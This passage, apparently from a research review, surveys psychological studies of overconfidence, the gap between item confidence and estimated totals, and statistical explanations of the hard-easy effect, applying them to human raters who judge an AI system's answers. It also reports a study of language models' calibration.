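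| Questions | Item confidence | Right | Total estimate | Confidence minus total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, selected | 66.7% | 52.9% | 50.6% | 16.1 points |
| First experiment, cities | 70.8% | 71.7% | 53.2% | 17.6 points |
| Second experiment, selected | 71.6% | 56.2% | 52.0% | 19.6 points |
| Second experiment, cities | 78.1% | 75.3% | 63.5% | 14.6 points |
| May, psychology | 81% | 72% | 63% | 18 points |

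The last column varies much less than the overconfidence scores, which run from about −1 to 15 points. Subtracting 17 points from mean confidence would reproduce every estimated total in the table to within three points. A group that did this would seem to judge its total very well when it was overconfident by about 17 points, and too pessimistically when it was less overconfident. Five averages can't show that people work this way, but they support a gap between confidence and estimated totals more firmly than they support the accuracy of either one.

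Cavalan, Vergnaud and de Gardelle also found a gap outside general knowledge, in three experiments on perceptual decisions (*From local to global estimations of confidence in perceptual decisions*). Participants were more overconfident about single decisions than about their performance over a whole series, and the researchers ruled out averaging errors as the reason. A lack of feedback may also contribute to low totals, since in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence* (2019) people without feedback underestimated their performance compared with people who had full feedback.

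Asking people about others can also produce lower estimates. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Allwood and Montgomery (1987), whose participants judged how difficult each of 80 questions would be for their peers. These ratings averaged 57%, close to the 61% the participants got right themselves, while their confidence in their own answers averaged 74%. Each rating was about a single question, so people can give lower figures without looking back over a batch. But the participants may simply have thought they knew more than their peers.

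### Hoffrage's later test

Hoffrage published three further experiments in 2011, though he had run them around 1990. In the first, German students did equally well on German and American city pairs, but their confidence averaged 79.5% for the German pairs and 72.3% for the American ones. They were overconfident by about four points on the German pairs and underconfident by about four on the American ones. Of the 56 students, 48 had a higher overconfidence score for Germany. Because both sets were random samples and the students did equally well on them, neither selection nor difficulty explains the difference. The students seem to have been surer about places they knew more about, although the extra knowledge didn't make them more accurate.

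In his third experiment, Austrian students were much more overconfident about pairs drawn from the 32 largest American cities than about pairs from the 75 largest. For some students, he also varied how many pairs contained one city they had heard of and one they hadn't. When there were more such pairs, accuracy and confidence rose together and overconfidence hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

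The students in this experiment also estimated how often they had been right. They had sorted the cities into those they knew something about, those they knew only by name and those they had never heard of. At the end, they gave an estimate for each combination, of which these are the three mixed ones:

| Pair | Cities drawn from | Item confidence | Right | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
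| Known and never heard of | 75 largest | 75.1% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
| Known and never heard of | 32 largest | 85.4% | 68.5% | 68.7% |
| Known and name only | 75 largest | 73.5% | 71.5% | 60.8% |
| Known and name only | 32 largest | 78.2% | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| Name only and never heard of | 75 largest | 60.9% | 65.0% | 50.5% |
| Name only and never heard of | 32 largest | 65.8% | 55.9% | 55.4% |

The estimates are at least ten points below confidence in every row. They are within three points of the truth for the 32 largest cities but 11 to 15 points too low for the 75 largest. This makes it hard to believe that people are overconfident about single answers yet excellent judges of how often they are right, as the results for the 32 largest cities alone would suggest. The estimates for those cities were close to the truth because accuracy was lower. Students who saw only those cities did four to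 12 points worse than the other group, though their estimates were four or five points higher.

The last pair of rows also shows people giving two incompatible frequencies. Hoffrage asked the students how often a city they have heard of is larger than one they haven't. Those who saw the 75 largest cities said 61.4% of the time. They could have expected to get 61% of these pairs right by choosing the name they knew, but they estimated that they had got 50.5% right. Their item confidence, 60.9%, almost exactly matched the reliability they had stated for the cue, as the theory predicts. But when they knew something about one of the cities, their confidence was five to 14 points higher than the reliability they stated.

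### When totals come out too high

When students in all these experiments misjudged their scores, they tended to put them too low. Mata (2023), in *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, found both kinds of error in the same people. He gave 90 students at the University of Heidelberg 18 general-knowledge questions and the three problems of the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a wrong answer that comes to mind immediately. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

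On general knowledge, the students got 11.39 questions right on average and estimated 9.62. On the trick problems, they got 1.69 out of three right (56%) and estimated 2.34 (78%). They were about as sure of their wrong answers to the trick problems as of their right answers to the general-knowledge questions. An earlier study with 59 students found the same pattern. Because Mata measured confidence in single answers on a scale from 1 to 9, we can't calculate from his results how large the gap was between that confidence and the totals.

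They do show how far a single person's total can be from the truth. On general knowledge, the students' estimates were too low on average by about 10% of the number of questions, but the typical student was off by about 15% in one direction or the other. An overseer who relied on one rater's total for a batch of 100 verdicts could easily be off by about 15 verdicts.

The estimates for the three problems may have been too high partly because the batch was so short, and not only because the problems were tricky. The students in Konstanz gave totals close to their item confidence when their batches were short. Mata's students could easily have remembered feeling sure of each answer and added up those feelings. Testing which explanation is right would require asking for a total after 50 trick problems.

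## Second view: people judge by the strength of the case before them

Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, attributed overconfidence to the way people weigh evidence, whereas Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed it to the questions that psychologists chose. In Griffin and Tversky's view, people base their confidence on how clearly the evidence points one way and give too little thought to how reliable it is. If this is right, a fairer choice of questions won't eliminate overconfidence.

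Their theory belongs to the heuristics and biases tradition, which Amos Tversky and fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. Researchers in this tradition hold that people judge uncertain matters using mental shortcuts (heuristics), which often work but also lead to predictable errors (biases).

### Strength and weight

A letter of recommendation can be glowing even if its writer hardly knows the candidate. Griffin and Tversky call the warmth of the letter its *strength* and the credibility of its writer its *weight*. If people respond mainly to strength, they will be overconfident when strength is high and weight is low, and underconfident when strength is low and weight is high.

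Tversky (1990), in *Decision Under Conflict*, a report to the US Air Force, enclosed an early draft of the article, which starts with a problem that has a calculable answer. Sixteen Stanford students imagined spinning a coin that lands on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. They saw several sets of results and judged how likely it was that the coin favoured heads. With h heads and t tails in n spins, and no reason beforehand to expect either side, the standard rule for updating probabilities (Bayes' rule) gives

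log(odds that the coin favours heads) = n × (h − t)/n × log(0.6/0.4)

The number of spins, n, is the weight of the evidence, and (h − t)/n, the lead of heads as a share of all spins, is its strength. Multiplying them leaves only h − t, so three heads in three spins are exactly as good evidence as ten heads in 17. The students did not treat them that way:

| Result | Correct probability | Median answer |
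|---|---|---|
| 3 heads in 3 spins | 77% | 85% |
| 4 heads in 5 spins | 77% | 80% |
| 6 heads in 9 spins | 77% | 66.9% |
| 10 heads in 17 spins | 77% | 59.5% |
| 5 heads in 5 spins | 88% | 92.5% |
| 19 heads in 33 spins | 88% | 60% |

Strength affected the answers about six times as much as weight, although the two should count equally. In ten of the twelve sets of results, the median answer was within four points of the percentage of heads, so many students may simply have reported that percentage.

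People also gave too little weight to what they knew before seeing the evidence. Another 40 students learned how common each kind of bias was among coins of a certain type. When nine in ten coins favoured heads and a coin landed heads on five of ten spins, the correct probability that it favoured heads was 90%, but the median answer was 60%. When only one in ten favoured heads and a coin landed heads on nine of ten spins, the correct probability was 74% and the median answer was 85%.

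Raters could easily make this mistake. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and a rater notices a date in one of its answers that looks too early. If such oddities are twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, a rater who thinks only about the oddity will mark the answer "incorrect" with 67% confidence. But the system gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the odds are 9 to 2 that this answer is right, and the rater's verdict has only an 18% chance of being correct.

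In a further experiment, 50 students saw nine heads in 12 spins and estimated the probability that the coin was of a type that lands heads 60% of the time. When the only other possibility was a fair coin, the right answer was 72% and the median answer was 75%. When the other possibility was a coin that lands tails 75% of the time, the right answer was 99.8%, because such a coin would hardly ever give nine heads, but the median answer was 80%. The students considered how well the result fitted the type they were asked about and largely ignored how badly it fitted the alternative. Similarly, a detailed explanation may persuade a rater that an AI's answer is correct, but it is no evidence of that if the system explains its wrong answers in just as much detail.

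### The game and the season

Griffin and Tversky use the example of a sportscaster who predicts every game of a season to explain why confidence in single predictions can differ from the estimated number of correct ones. The sportscaster compares the two teams in each game and is more confident the further the arguments favour one side. To estimate how many predictions will come true, the sportscaster considers how hard games are to predict, how much they know and how well they have done before. They might be 80% sure of each prediction and still expect only 65 out of 100 to be right.

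This is much like Gigerenzer's story of the wine taster. Both sides think people base the two judgments on different evidence and don't reconcile them, but they disagree about whether confidence in single answers is accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues expect it to be accurate when the bottles are typical, while Griffin and Tversky expect people to be overconfident even about typical bottles whenever they form a strong impression from thin evidence.

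Tversky and Griffin had already accepted in their draft that overconfidence shrinks or disappears when people estimate their overall success rate. They compared this to thinking that each of one's beliefs is true while also thinking that some of them are false. Someone who is 90% sure of each of 100 answers can consistently expect ten to be wrong, but not 25.

The draft also describes cases of underconfidence. Sixty students predicted which statements they would choose in a poll on social and political questions. When they took the poll a couple of months later, 87% of their predictions were right, though their mean confidence had been 81%. In another study, students interviewed a stranger for five minutes and then predicted how they and the stranger would each play a game in which players could cooperate or take advantage of each other. Their mean confidence was 84% for their own moves and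 83% for the stranger's, but they were right 81% of the time about themselves and 68% about the stranger.

Tversky and Griffin suggest that the students formed equally strong impressions of both players but had much weightier evidence about themselves. That is plausible, but they did not measure the weight of the evidence in these studies, and they admit that such evidence doesn't divide neatly into strength and weight. Without a separate measure, a researcher can easily call evidence weighty just because people's judgments were accurate. The coin experiments are better support because the number of spins fixes the weight in advance.

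### Overconfidence on questions nobody had picked to mislead

Griffin and Tversky tested the selection argument by drawing pairs of American states at random and asking people which state ranked higher on an attribute such as population. Brenner and colleagues report that mean confidence on the population questions was 75% and accuracy was 68%. People were overconfident about every attribute, and more so about the harder ones.

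A random draw can't favour misleading pairs, so this result counts against the claim that fair sampling makes confidence accurate. A defender could reply that people had learned their cues from some other set of places, as with Hoffrage's American cities, but would have to name that set in advance. Still, seven points is only about half the overconfidence that Gigerenzer and colleagues found on their selected questions, so selection might explain part of the overconfidence in ordinary tests.

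Brenner and colleagues also cite a review by Juslin, Olsson and Björkman of about 25 data sets, all from randomly sampled questions. Average confidence across the sets was accurate, as Gigerenzer and colleagues would expect. But people were overconfident, by seven points on average, in all five sets where they got 65% or less right, and underconfident, by five points on average, in all four where they got more than 78% right. Brenner and colleagues conclude that difficulty matters more than how the questions are selected, though they accept that some of this pattern follows from arithmetic alone. They wrote in 1996 that they knew of no evidence that random sampling reduces overconfidence beyond its effect on difficulty. Juslin, Winman and Olsson reported such evidence in 2000.

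Forecasts, like the basketball predictions that Ronis and Yates studied, also avoid the problem. Tversky and Griffin asked 111 students about 12 events due within two weeks, such as whether the San Francisco 49ers would win or tie their next two games. Mean confidence was 77% and accuracy was 62%.

This 15-point difference is less reliable than it seems from the number of students. The researchers chose the events and could, by chance, have picked ones that sounded likelier than they were. All the students also made predictions about the same 12 events, so adding more students would not reduce the effect of an upset. If nearly everyone made the same prediction about an event, a single upset would lower accuracy by about eight points, and two could account for the whole difference.

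An experiment by Heath and Tversky in the same report is harder to explain by the choice of questions. Some students considered themselves experts on football but not politics, and others the reverse. Each student predicted 20 football games and 20 political results. The researchers then paired predictions from each student's strong and weak fields that the student had given the same probability. The students gave these predictions an average probability of about 70%, but only about 65% came true in the weak field and 60% in the strong one.

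Football was the strong field for some students and the weak field for others, so misleading football questions alone would not produce this pattern. The students' feeling of expertise seems to have raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Hoffrage's German students, who were surer about German cities than American ones without being more accurate, may have made the same mistake. This is a reason to check specialist raters' confidence as carefully as anyone else's, even if specialists are correct more often.

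### One person or everyone with the same profile

People might also be overconfident because they find it unnatural to put a probability on a single case. Brenner and colleagues tested this by asking people for both a probability and a frequency based on the same evidence.

The researchers first gave a personality questionnaire to 206 Stanford students, called targets. The targets rated themselves on three scales: extrovert or introvert, analytic or intuitive, and adaptive or decisive. They then answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences, such as whether they were often late for class, and chose between 28 pairs of occupations. The researchers used the average rating on each scale to divide the targets into eight profiles.

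Another 39 students predicted the targets' answers to all 78 items from the profile alone. They did this for two profiles, one extroverted, intuitive and decisive, the other introverted, analytic and decisive. Some students predicted the answers of one person drawn at random from everyone with that profile and gave their confidence in each prediction. The others predicted the majority's answer and estimated the size of the majority. Both groups used a scale from 50% to 100%.

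The chance that a randomly chosen member of a group said "yes" equals the share of the group who did. The two questions therefore have the same right answer, and the students gave nearly the same figures for both. The two conditions differed significantly on eight items for one profile and ten for the other, at a threshold that would produce about eight by chance. Across both conditions, mean confidence was 72.1% and accuracy was 59.6%, so overconfidence was 12.5 points. With only about 20 students in each condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the gap between confidence and totals in Konstanz.

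For the introverted profile, the students estimated an average majority of 72%, while the true average was 56%. Their estimates were too high for 87% of the items. Asking for a percentage of people did not make the students cautious.

To find out what the predictions were based on, Brenner and colleagues asked 127 other people which answer to each item was more typical of a given profile. These judgments correlated 0.96 with the predictions for the introverted profile and 0.89 with those for the extroverted one, where 1 would be a perfect match. The students had apparently judged by the strength of the evidence, meaning how well an answer suited the description.

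The students who predicted from a profile would have done better to ignore it. Two other groups of students, who had seen no profiles, estimated what percentage of their fellow students would choose each answer. Their estimates correlated 0.61 and 0.75 with the real answers of the targets in the two profile groups, while the predictions made from the profiles correlated only 0.48 and 0.55. The profiles contained some useful information, but they drew attention away from better information that the students already had.

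When the researchers repeated the study at Tel Aviv University, mean confidence was 76.9% and accuracy was 56.7%, even though the five most accurate students could each win $20. This second study confirmed the overconfidence but did not test the agreement between probabilities and frequencies, because the 86 students made predictions only about individuals.

The frequencies in this experiment were group estimates. Brenner and colleagues did not ask for total estimates, that is, how many of the 78 predictions each student expected to get right. If the sportscaster example is a good guide, the total estimates would have been lower than 72%, because that question would have made the students think about how hard such predictions are.

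The result undermines Gigerenzer's 1991 claim that overconfidence disappears once experimenters stop confusing single events with frequencies, because here overconfidence persisted after that change. But the result doesn't contradict the findings from Konstanz, where students estimated their own scores, or the explanation Gigerenzer and colleagues gave for them. Brenner and colleagues accept that the gap between confidence and estimated totals is real and attribute it to a difference in evidence.

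Selection could also explain the experiment's result. The researchers chose the 78 items to cover a wide range and did not sample them from a defined population. Their "extroverts" included anyone slightly above the average on a six-box scale. The students may have had accurate knowledge of strongly extroverted people and applied it to a group with many mild cases. Griffin and Tversky would call this strong evidence with little weight, and Gigerenzer and colleagues could call it a reference class that didn't match the people in the study.

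Asking a rater "Of 100 answers like this one, how many are correct?" may therefore elicit the same impression, restated as a frequency. If the rater's only evidence is that the answer looks careful, they will probably overestimate how many careful-looking answers are correct, just as they overestimate the chance that this one is.

The wording could still affect what raters do. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1992), the final report on the same grant, describes a study in which physicians were more likely to order an extra test when considering one patient than when considering a group of similar patients. A rater might likewise be more willing to send a single answer for a second check than to recommend second checks for every answer of that type.

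### Asking different people or the same people

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, compared the two kinds of question for plans and for general knowledge. In the planning studies, students judged how likely they were to finish real projects on time, or estimated how many of a set of projects they would finish on time. When different students answered the two questions, their answers differed little, and both groups were too optimistic. When the same students answered both, their frequency estimates were more cautious than their confidence in the single projects, but still too optimistic. The general knowledge studies led them to the same broad conclusion, that a frequency question doesn't by itself make people more accurate.

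Students get their test scores back as numbers, but few keep a record of how many deadlines they have missed. This difference between tests and plans may matter. Raters without feedback are in a similar position to students planning projects, so their estimated totals may also be too optimistic.

In the Konstanz experiments, every student gave both confidence figures and totals, so the low totals may have depended partly on having just given the confidence figures. Someone who has marked 50 confidence figures may assume that the experimenter wants something new from the total, or may remember the answers that felt doubtful. A rater who gives only a total might be less cautious. An overseer could test this by asking some raters for both and others for the total alone.

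### The 1996 exchange

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer's criticisms in *Psychological Review* in 1996, and Gigerenzer (1996) replied in the same issue with *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*. Much of the exchange was about other errors of judgment, but three of the disagreements bear on confidence.

Kahneman and Tversky took Gigerenzer's main empirical claim to be that frequencies reliably eliminate errors of judgment, and they pointed to frequency judgments with large biases. Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed this. He is right about the 1991 theory, in which he and his colleagues predicted when frequency judgments would be wrong, including the low totals on representative questions. But his own summaries make the misunderstanding easy. In the reply, he writes that overconfidence "completely disappears" under the right conditions, without adding that students in the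 same experiments underestimated their totals for the city questions.

Gigerenzer in turn objected that the heuristics were too vague to test. One of them, *representativeness*, is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it matches a description or a typical case. When people neglect background frequencies, a researcher can attribute this to representativeness, and when they rely on them too much, to "anchoring", the habit of staying too close to a starting figure. No result could then count against the approach. Kahneman and Tversky replied that researchers can measure representativeness by experiment, so they don't need to define it beforehand. Brenner and colleagues had done this by asking a separate group which answers were typical of each profile, and their measurements predicted the students' answers very well. Gigerenzer still wanted an account of the mental steps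 that produce such a judgment, which a correlation doesn't provide.

The distinction between strength and weight answers part of this objection. It explains with one principle why people are too cautious about large samples and too confident about small ones, and the students with the coins made both errors where the theory predicted. But Tversky and Griffin say their account gives only the direction of the error. An overseer could use it to guess that raters will be too sure of fluent answers they have barely checked, but not to work out how many points to subtract from their confidence ratings.

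The deepest disagreement was over whether researchers may compare confidence in single cases with frequencies. Gigerenzer repeated the frequentist objection to applying the laws of probability to every statement about a single event. Kahneman and Tversky answered that the public doesn't share this reluctance. Most people would agree, for example, that a person is more likely to die within a year than within a week.

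Gigerenzer replied that if a patient is close to death, a sensible person may call death within a week more likely than death within a year, because they take the question to mean this week or the rest of the year. He also found it odd to defend a standard by appealing to the intuitions of people who supposedly keep violating it.

His point about meaning is strong for a word like "probable", which can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, but much weaker for percentages that an experimenter has explained. As Brenner and colleagues point out, participants in studies of confidence are told that 70% of the statements they mark 70% should turn out to be true, and in several experiments their pay has depended on it. Many students in the second Konstanz experiment were given the same instruction but, by their own later estimates, did not follow it. Brenner and colleagues give the example of a lawyer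 who tells clients that they have a 99% chance of winning but is right in only 75% of such cases, which gives a client who learns of it good reason to be upset.

People also act on these figures. Students in Heath and Tversky's study could bet on their own predictions or on a lottery with the same stated chance of winning. In the field they knew well, they preferred to bet on their predictions. These came true less often than the lottery paid out, so the preference cost them about 15% of their expected winnings.

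## Third view: much of the hard-easy effect is statistical

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of two-choice questions when they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident when they got more than that. Gigerenzer and colleagues attributed this hard-easy effect to the way experimenters choose questions. Griffin and Tversky thought it arose because people judge by the strength of evidence and neglect its weight. Other researchers argued that the way psychologists measure confidence and accuracy would produce much of the effect even if people's thinking were unbiased.

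Juslin and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. Each can also give two raters different overconfidence scores even when both know their own reliability equally well.

### Errors at the ends of the scale

The confidence people write down may differ a little from what they believe, perhaps because they use the scale carelessly. In the middle of the scale these errors tend to cancel out, but at the ends they can only move answers toward the middle.

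Suppose a rater uses a scale from 50% to 100%, and random error moves each figure up 10 points half the time and down 10 points the other half, unless the scale stops it. In a very hard batch the rater can only guess, so every verdict has a 50% chance of being right. The rater writes 60% half the time and 50% the other half, so mean confidence is 55% and the overconfidence score is 5 points. In a very easy batch the rater is certain and always right, but writes 90% half the time and 100% the other half, so the mean is 95% and the score is −5. If every verdict has a 75% chance of being right, the figures are 65% and 85%, and the score is zero. Overconfidence therefore changes to underconfidence at 75% accuracy, as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found.

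In an extreme case, a person might ignore the questions and spread their confidence ratings evenly over the scale. Their confidence would average 75% on every set, so they would be 25 points overconfident on a set where they got half right and 25 points underconfident on a set where they got everything right.

Errors of this kind also affect calibration at each level of confidence. Some answers marked 100% come from people who were only 90% sure, and some marked 50% come from people who leaned slightly towards their answer. The Konstanz students fit this pattern. They got some of the answers they marked 100% wrong, and did better than chance on those they marked 50%. But real overconfidence would also produce mistakes at 100%, so the pattern doesn't prove that the errors were random.

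### Luck in the accuracy figure

The overconfidence score is mean confidence minus the proportion right, so good luck raises a rater's accuracy and lowers their score by the same amount.

Juslin and colleagues illustrate this with four invented cases, which could be four raters. Each rater has a true success rate of 75%, reports 75% confidence in every verdict, and judges 20 checked items. By chance, two of them get 16 right (80%) and two get 14 right (70%). The first pair's confidence is 5 points below their accuracy and the second pair's is 5 points above, so the less accurate raters look overconfident, although all four are equally able and perfectly calibrated. Differences this small are common by chance, because the standard deviation of the proportion right over 20 such verdicts is about 10 points.

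Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out when the effect will appear. Let d be the proportion right on a set of questions and f the mean confidence. Across many sets, the covariance of accuracy with the overconfidence score is

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

where sd is a standard deviation and corr a correlation. A negative covariance means that overconfidence tends to fall as accuracy rises, which is the hard-easy effect. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the covariance must be negative if mean confidence varies less from set to set than accuracy does.

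Both terrible and perfect judges show the effect. Merkle mentions the occasional student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes. That student's confidence is unrelated to the questions, so the correlation is zero and the covariance is negative. For a judge who knows the exact chance of being right on every item, accuracy equals mean confidence plus luck, so the overconfidence score is that luck with its sign reversed.

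For judges between these extremes, Merkle assumed that people know their chance t of being right on each item but report it with a random error of variance σ². If all the sets come from the same pool of items, the effect appears whenever

σ² < the average of t(1 − t)

When the chances are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the right-hand side is 0.167. Estimates of σ² from real experiments range from about 0.015 to 0.03. The effect should therefore appear in almost every realistic experiment, unless people are nearly certain about every item. Merkle concludes that researchers can't use its presence to tell good judges from bad ones or to support one theory of confidence over another.

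Gigerenzer and colleagues had pointed to studies in which people were more overconfident on the easier of two question sets. Merkle replies that two sets can easily go against a trend that holds across many, so a single pair is a poor test of any theory.

This proof concerns the direction of the effect, but the size of the effect can still be informative. Suppose true success rates vary across batches around 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a rater always knows the difficulty of a batch. For every 10-point fall in measured accuracy, luck alone would then raise the overconfidence score by about 4.7 points in batches of 20, but by only about 0.3 points in batches of 500. A steep trend across long batches would therefore need another explanation.

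Researchers can also remove the effect of luck by using some questions to measure difficulty and the rest to measure overconfidence, so that a lucky run cannot affect both figures. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999) did this in *Overconfidence* and found that overconfidence differed between subjects but did not depend on difficulty.

### Regression toward the mean

When two quantities are only loosely related, as confidence and accuracy are, cases that are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other.

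Suppose a rater judges 50 hard items, with a 60% chance of being right on each, and 50 easy ones, with a 90% chance. The rater recognises which kind an item is four times out of five and writes 60% or 90% accordingly. On average, the overseer would see these results:

| Items | Mean confidence | Right | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Easy | 84% | 90% | −6 points |
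| Marked 60% | 60% | 66% | −6 points |
| Marked 90% | 90% | 84% | 6 points |
| All 100 | 75% | 75% | 0 |

If the overseer groups the items by difficulty, the rater shows a hard-easy effect. If the overseer groups them by confidence, the same rater seems too sure of the confident verdicts and not sure enough of the doubtful ones.

*Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) used this point to explain a conflict between two lines of research. Psychologists who studied how people revise their opinions compared answers with the correct probability and generally found people too cautious. Those who studied calibration grouped answers by stated confidence and generally found people too sure. Erev and colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They also reproduced both with a model in which people make a true judgment and report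 it with random error.

Some regression is more than measurement noise. If a rater would misread the same items again tomorrow, the overconfidence on those items is real. Juslin and colleagues accept this but doubt that it reflects a bias in thinking, such as the proposed tendency to search memory mainly for reasons that support one's answer. That tendency should make people overconfident on easy items too, and it is hard to see why they would start looking for opposing reasons once accuracy passed 75%.

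### How much of the effect remains

Juslin and colleagues reviewed the data available to them in June 1998 to see how much of the hard-easy effect these explanations account for. They included studies in which people answered two-choice general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. They counted a set of questions as representative only if the study explicitly reported random sampling.

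| | 95 selected sets | 35 representative sets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence score | 9 points | 1 point |
| Average size of score, ignoring its sign | 10 points | 3 points |

People were equally confident on the selected and representative sets, and only their accuracy differed. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this, but the selected sets were also harder. Juslin and colleagues therefore compared the representative sets that had less than 70% accuracy with selected sets of equal accuracy, which averaged 65% in both groups. The overconfidence score was 10 points for the 29 selected sets and 5 points for the 12 representative ones.

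At equal difficulty, the "selected" sets had about five points more overconfidence than the representative sets. The true difference may be larger, because the "selected" category included every study that didn't describe its sampling in detail, and some of those sets may have been close to random samples. But the studies also differed in other ways, and about half of the representative sets came from the reviewers' own laboratory.

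The reviewers then measured how steeply overconfidence fell as accuracy rose, using the full data from 17 representative sets from their own laboratory, almost 40,000 answers in total. The slope was −0.63, so a set with 10 points lower accuracy had an overconfidence score about six points higher. They corrected the slope for errors at the ends of the scale, using a model of random error fitted to the answers, and for luck in the accuracy figure, using the method of Klayman and colleagues.

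| Correction | Slope | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.63 | ±0.31 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 | ±0.31 |
| Luck in the accuracy figure | −0.42 | ±0.27 |
| Both | −0.20 | ±0.27 |

The two corrections removed about two-thirds of the slope. The remaining slope isn't reliably different from zero, but the margin of error includes −0.47, so the result doesn't show that the effect is gone. Juslin and colleagues warn that mistakes in the two corrections could add up.

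The correction for the ends of the scale may also remove part of a real bias along with the noise. Merkle reports that the random error in such models probably includes some systematic bias. For example, the models can reproduce the judgments of people who give too little weight to the alternative they rejected.

### Overconfidence that no plot can remove

Brenner and colleagues accept much of this, calling the hard-easy effect "as much a statistical as a psychological phenomenon". They object only when critics use regression to explain away overconfidence itself. If mean confidence exceeds mean accuracy over a whole set of answers, regrouping them won't change that. In the table of 100 verdicts above, the score changes sign with the grouping, but the bottom row stays the same.

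Their own experiment on personality profiles shows the difference. The students' estimates of the majorities were only weakly related to the true figures, with a correlation of 0.22, so the line predicting the true figures from the estimates had a very different slope from the line predicting the estimates from the true figures. But both lines passed through the point given by the average estimate and the average true figure, which were 16 points apart. Harvey (1997) also complained in *Confidence in judgment* that critics who cite regression seem to mean something quite different by "overconfidence".

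This is a good answer to the argument from regression. It doesn't address errors at the ends of the scale, which raise mean confidence itself when questions are hard, but those errors seem too small to explain the results. With as much error as Juslin and colleagues estimated, people who got 60% right would be overconfident by about three points. The students who made predictions from personality profiles were about that accurate, and they were overconfident by 12.5 points. On Griffin and Tversky's state populations, the same amount of error would account for less than two of the seven points.

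Some of the researchers who developed the error model also found overconfidence that the model could not explain. In *On the Importance of Random Error in the Study of Probability Judgment*, Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997) devised a way to separate bias from random error and applied it to a new study. People were clearly more overconfident than perfectly calibrated judges with random error would be. Klayman and colleagues also found an overall bias toward overconfidence in their three experiments, with little of it on two-choice questions and much more when people gave ranges for unknown quantities.

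Juslin and colleagues proposed a stricter test. They would accept a general bias toward overconfidence if people were overconfident on representative questions that they answered with more than 75% accuracy, because the statistical effects push toward underconfidence there. They found no study with a significant result of this kind. The full-scale group in the second Konstanz experiment comes close, because it was slightly overconfident on the cities with accuracy at about 75%, but the review covered only the half scale. The test could easily fail to detect a bias of two or three points, because the statistical effects would cancel it out.

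For two-choice questions drawn at random, the evidence is therefore consistent with a small general bias, but it doesn't support the large bias that raw results from hard, selected questions suggest.

The statistical view does much less to explain the confidence-frequency effect. On the Konstanz city questions, accuracy was close enough to 75% for errors at the two ends of the scale to roughly balance, yet participants' confidence in individual answers was still far above their estimates of how many they had got right. Random errors in individual confidence ratings do not explain a gap that large.

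### Difficulty that the judge can't see

Later work suggests that even an ideal judge with no random error in reporting would show a hard-easy effect. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, simulated a judge who watches moving dots and decides whether they drift left or right. On easy trials many dots move together, and on the hardest trials none do. The judge knows how common each level of difficulty is but not how difficult a given trial is.

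When no dots move together, the judge can be right only half the time. But the random movements eventually seem to favour one direction, and the judge then decides, reasonably believing that this direction is more likely than not. The judge is therefore overconfident on the hardest trials and, for a similar reason, underconfident on the easiest. Across all trials, the judge is perfectly calibrated. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (2021) reports the same pattern in a related model of monkeys' decisions.

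On this account, the effect arises because the experimenter sorts the trials by something the judge didn't know. Drugowitsch and colleagues add that a judge who expects the wrong mix of easy and hard trials will be truly miscalibrated, even over the whole set.

Raters often can't see how difficult an item is. Suppose an AI system makes subtle mistakes in tax law but few in chemistry, and its answers on both look equally sound. A rater who is right on 60% of the tax answers and 90% of the chemistry answers might reasonably report 75% confidence for all of them. If there are equal numbers of each, the rater is well calibrated overall. But an overseer who sends this rater only tax answers, and relies on the 75% figure, will expect a quarter of the verdicts to be wrong when 40% are.

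When people can see how difficult an item is, failing to adjust their confidence for it is a fault in their judgment. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) consider regression toward the mean the simplest explanation of the hard-easy effect in people. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, they designed a test of whether AI models show the effect too.

In the test, researchers gave 11 language models, released in 2025 or earlier, a person's sex and minimum age. The models guessed the age at which the person would die and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year range. The researchers calculated the true probability for each guess from US life tables, so luck did not affect the accuracy figures.

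For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. Ten of the 11 models made almost equally good guesses, with average success rates between 53.0% and 54.5%. They differed greatly in how they responded to difficulty. For every 10-point rise in difficulty, overconfidence rose by about 10 points for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly responded to the size of the range, and by half a point for DeepSeek-R1. These results are for models, not people, but they show that the size of a hard-easy effect can separate good judges from bad ones when the difficulty is visible and the true chances are known.

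### Comparing one rater with another

If an overseer gives the 50 hard items from the earlier example to one rater and the 50 easy ones to another, and both recognise difficulty equally well, the rater with the hard items will have an overconfidence score of about 6 points and the other about −6. The overseer may conclude that only the first rater is overconfident. In the 35 representative sets that Juslin and colleagues reviewed, the slope of overconfidence against percentage correct was −0.53. At that rate, people who get 60% right would score about 16 points higher than people who get 90% right. An overseer who sends the hardest items to the best raters could make those raters look the most overconfident.

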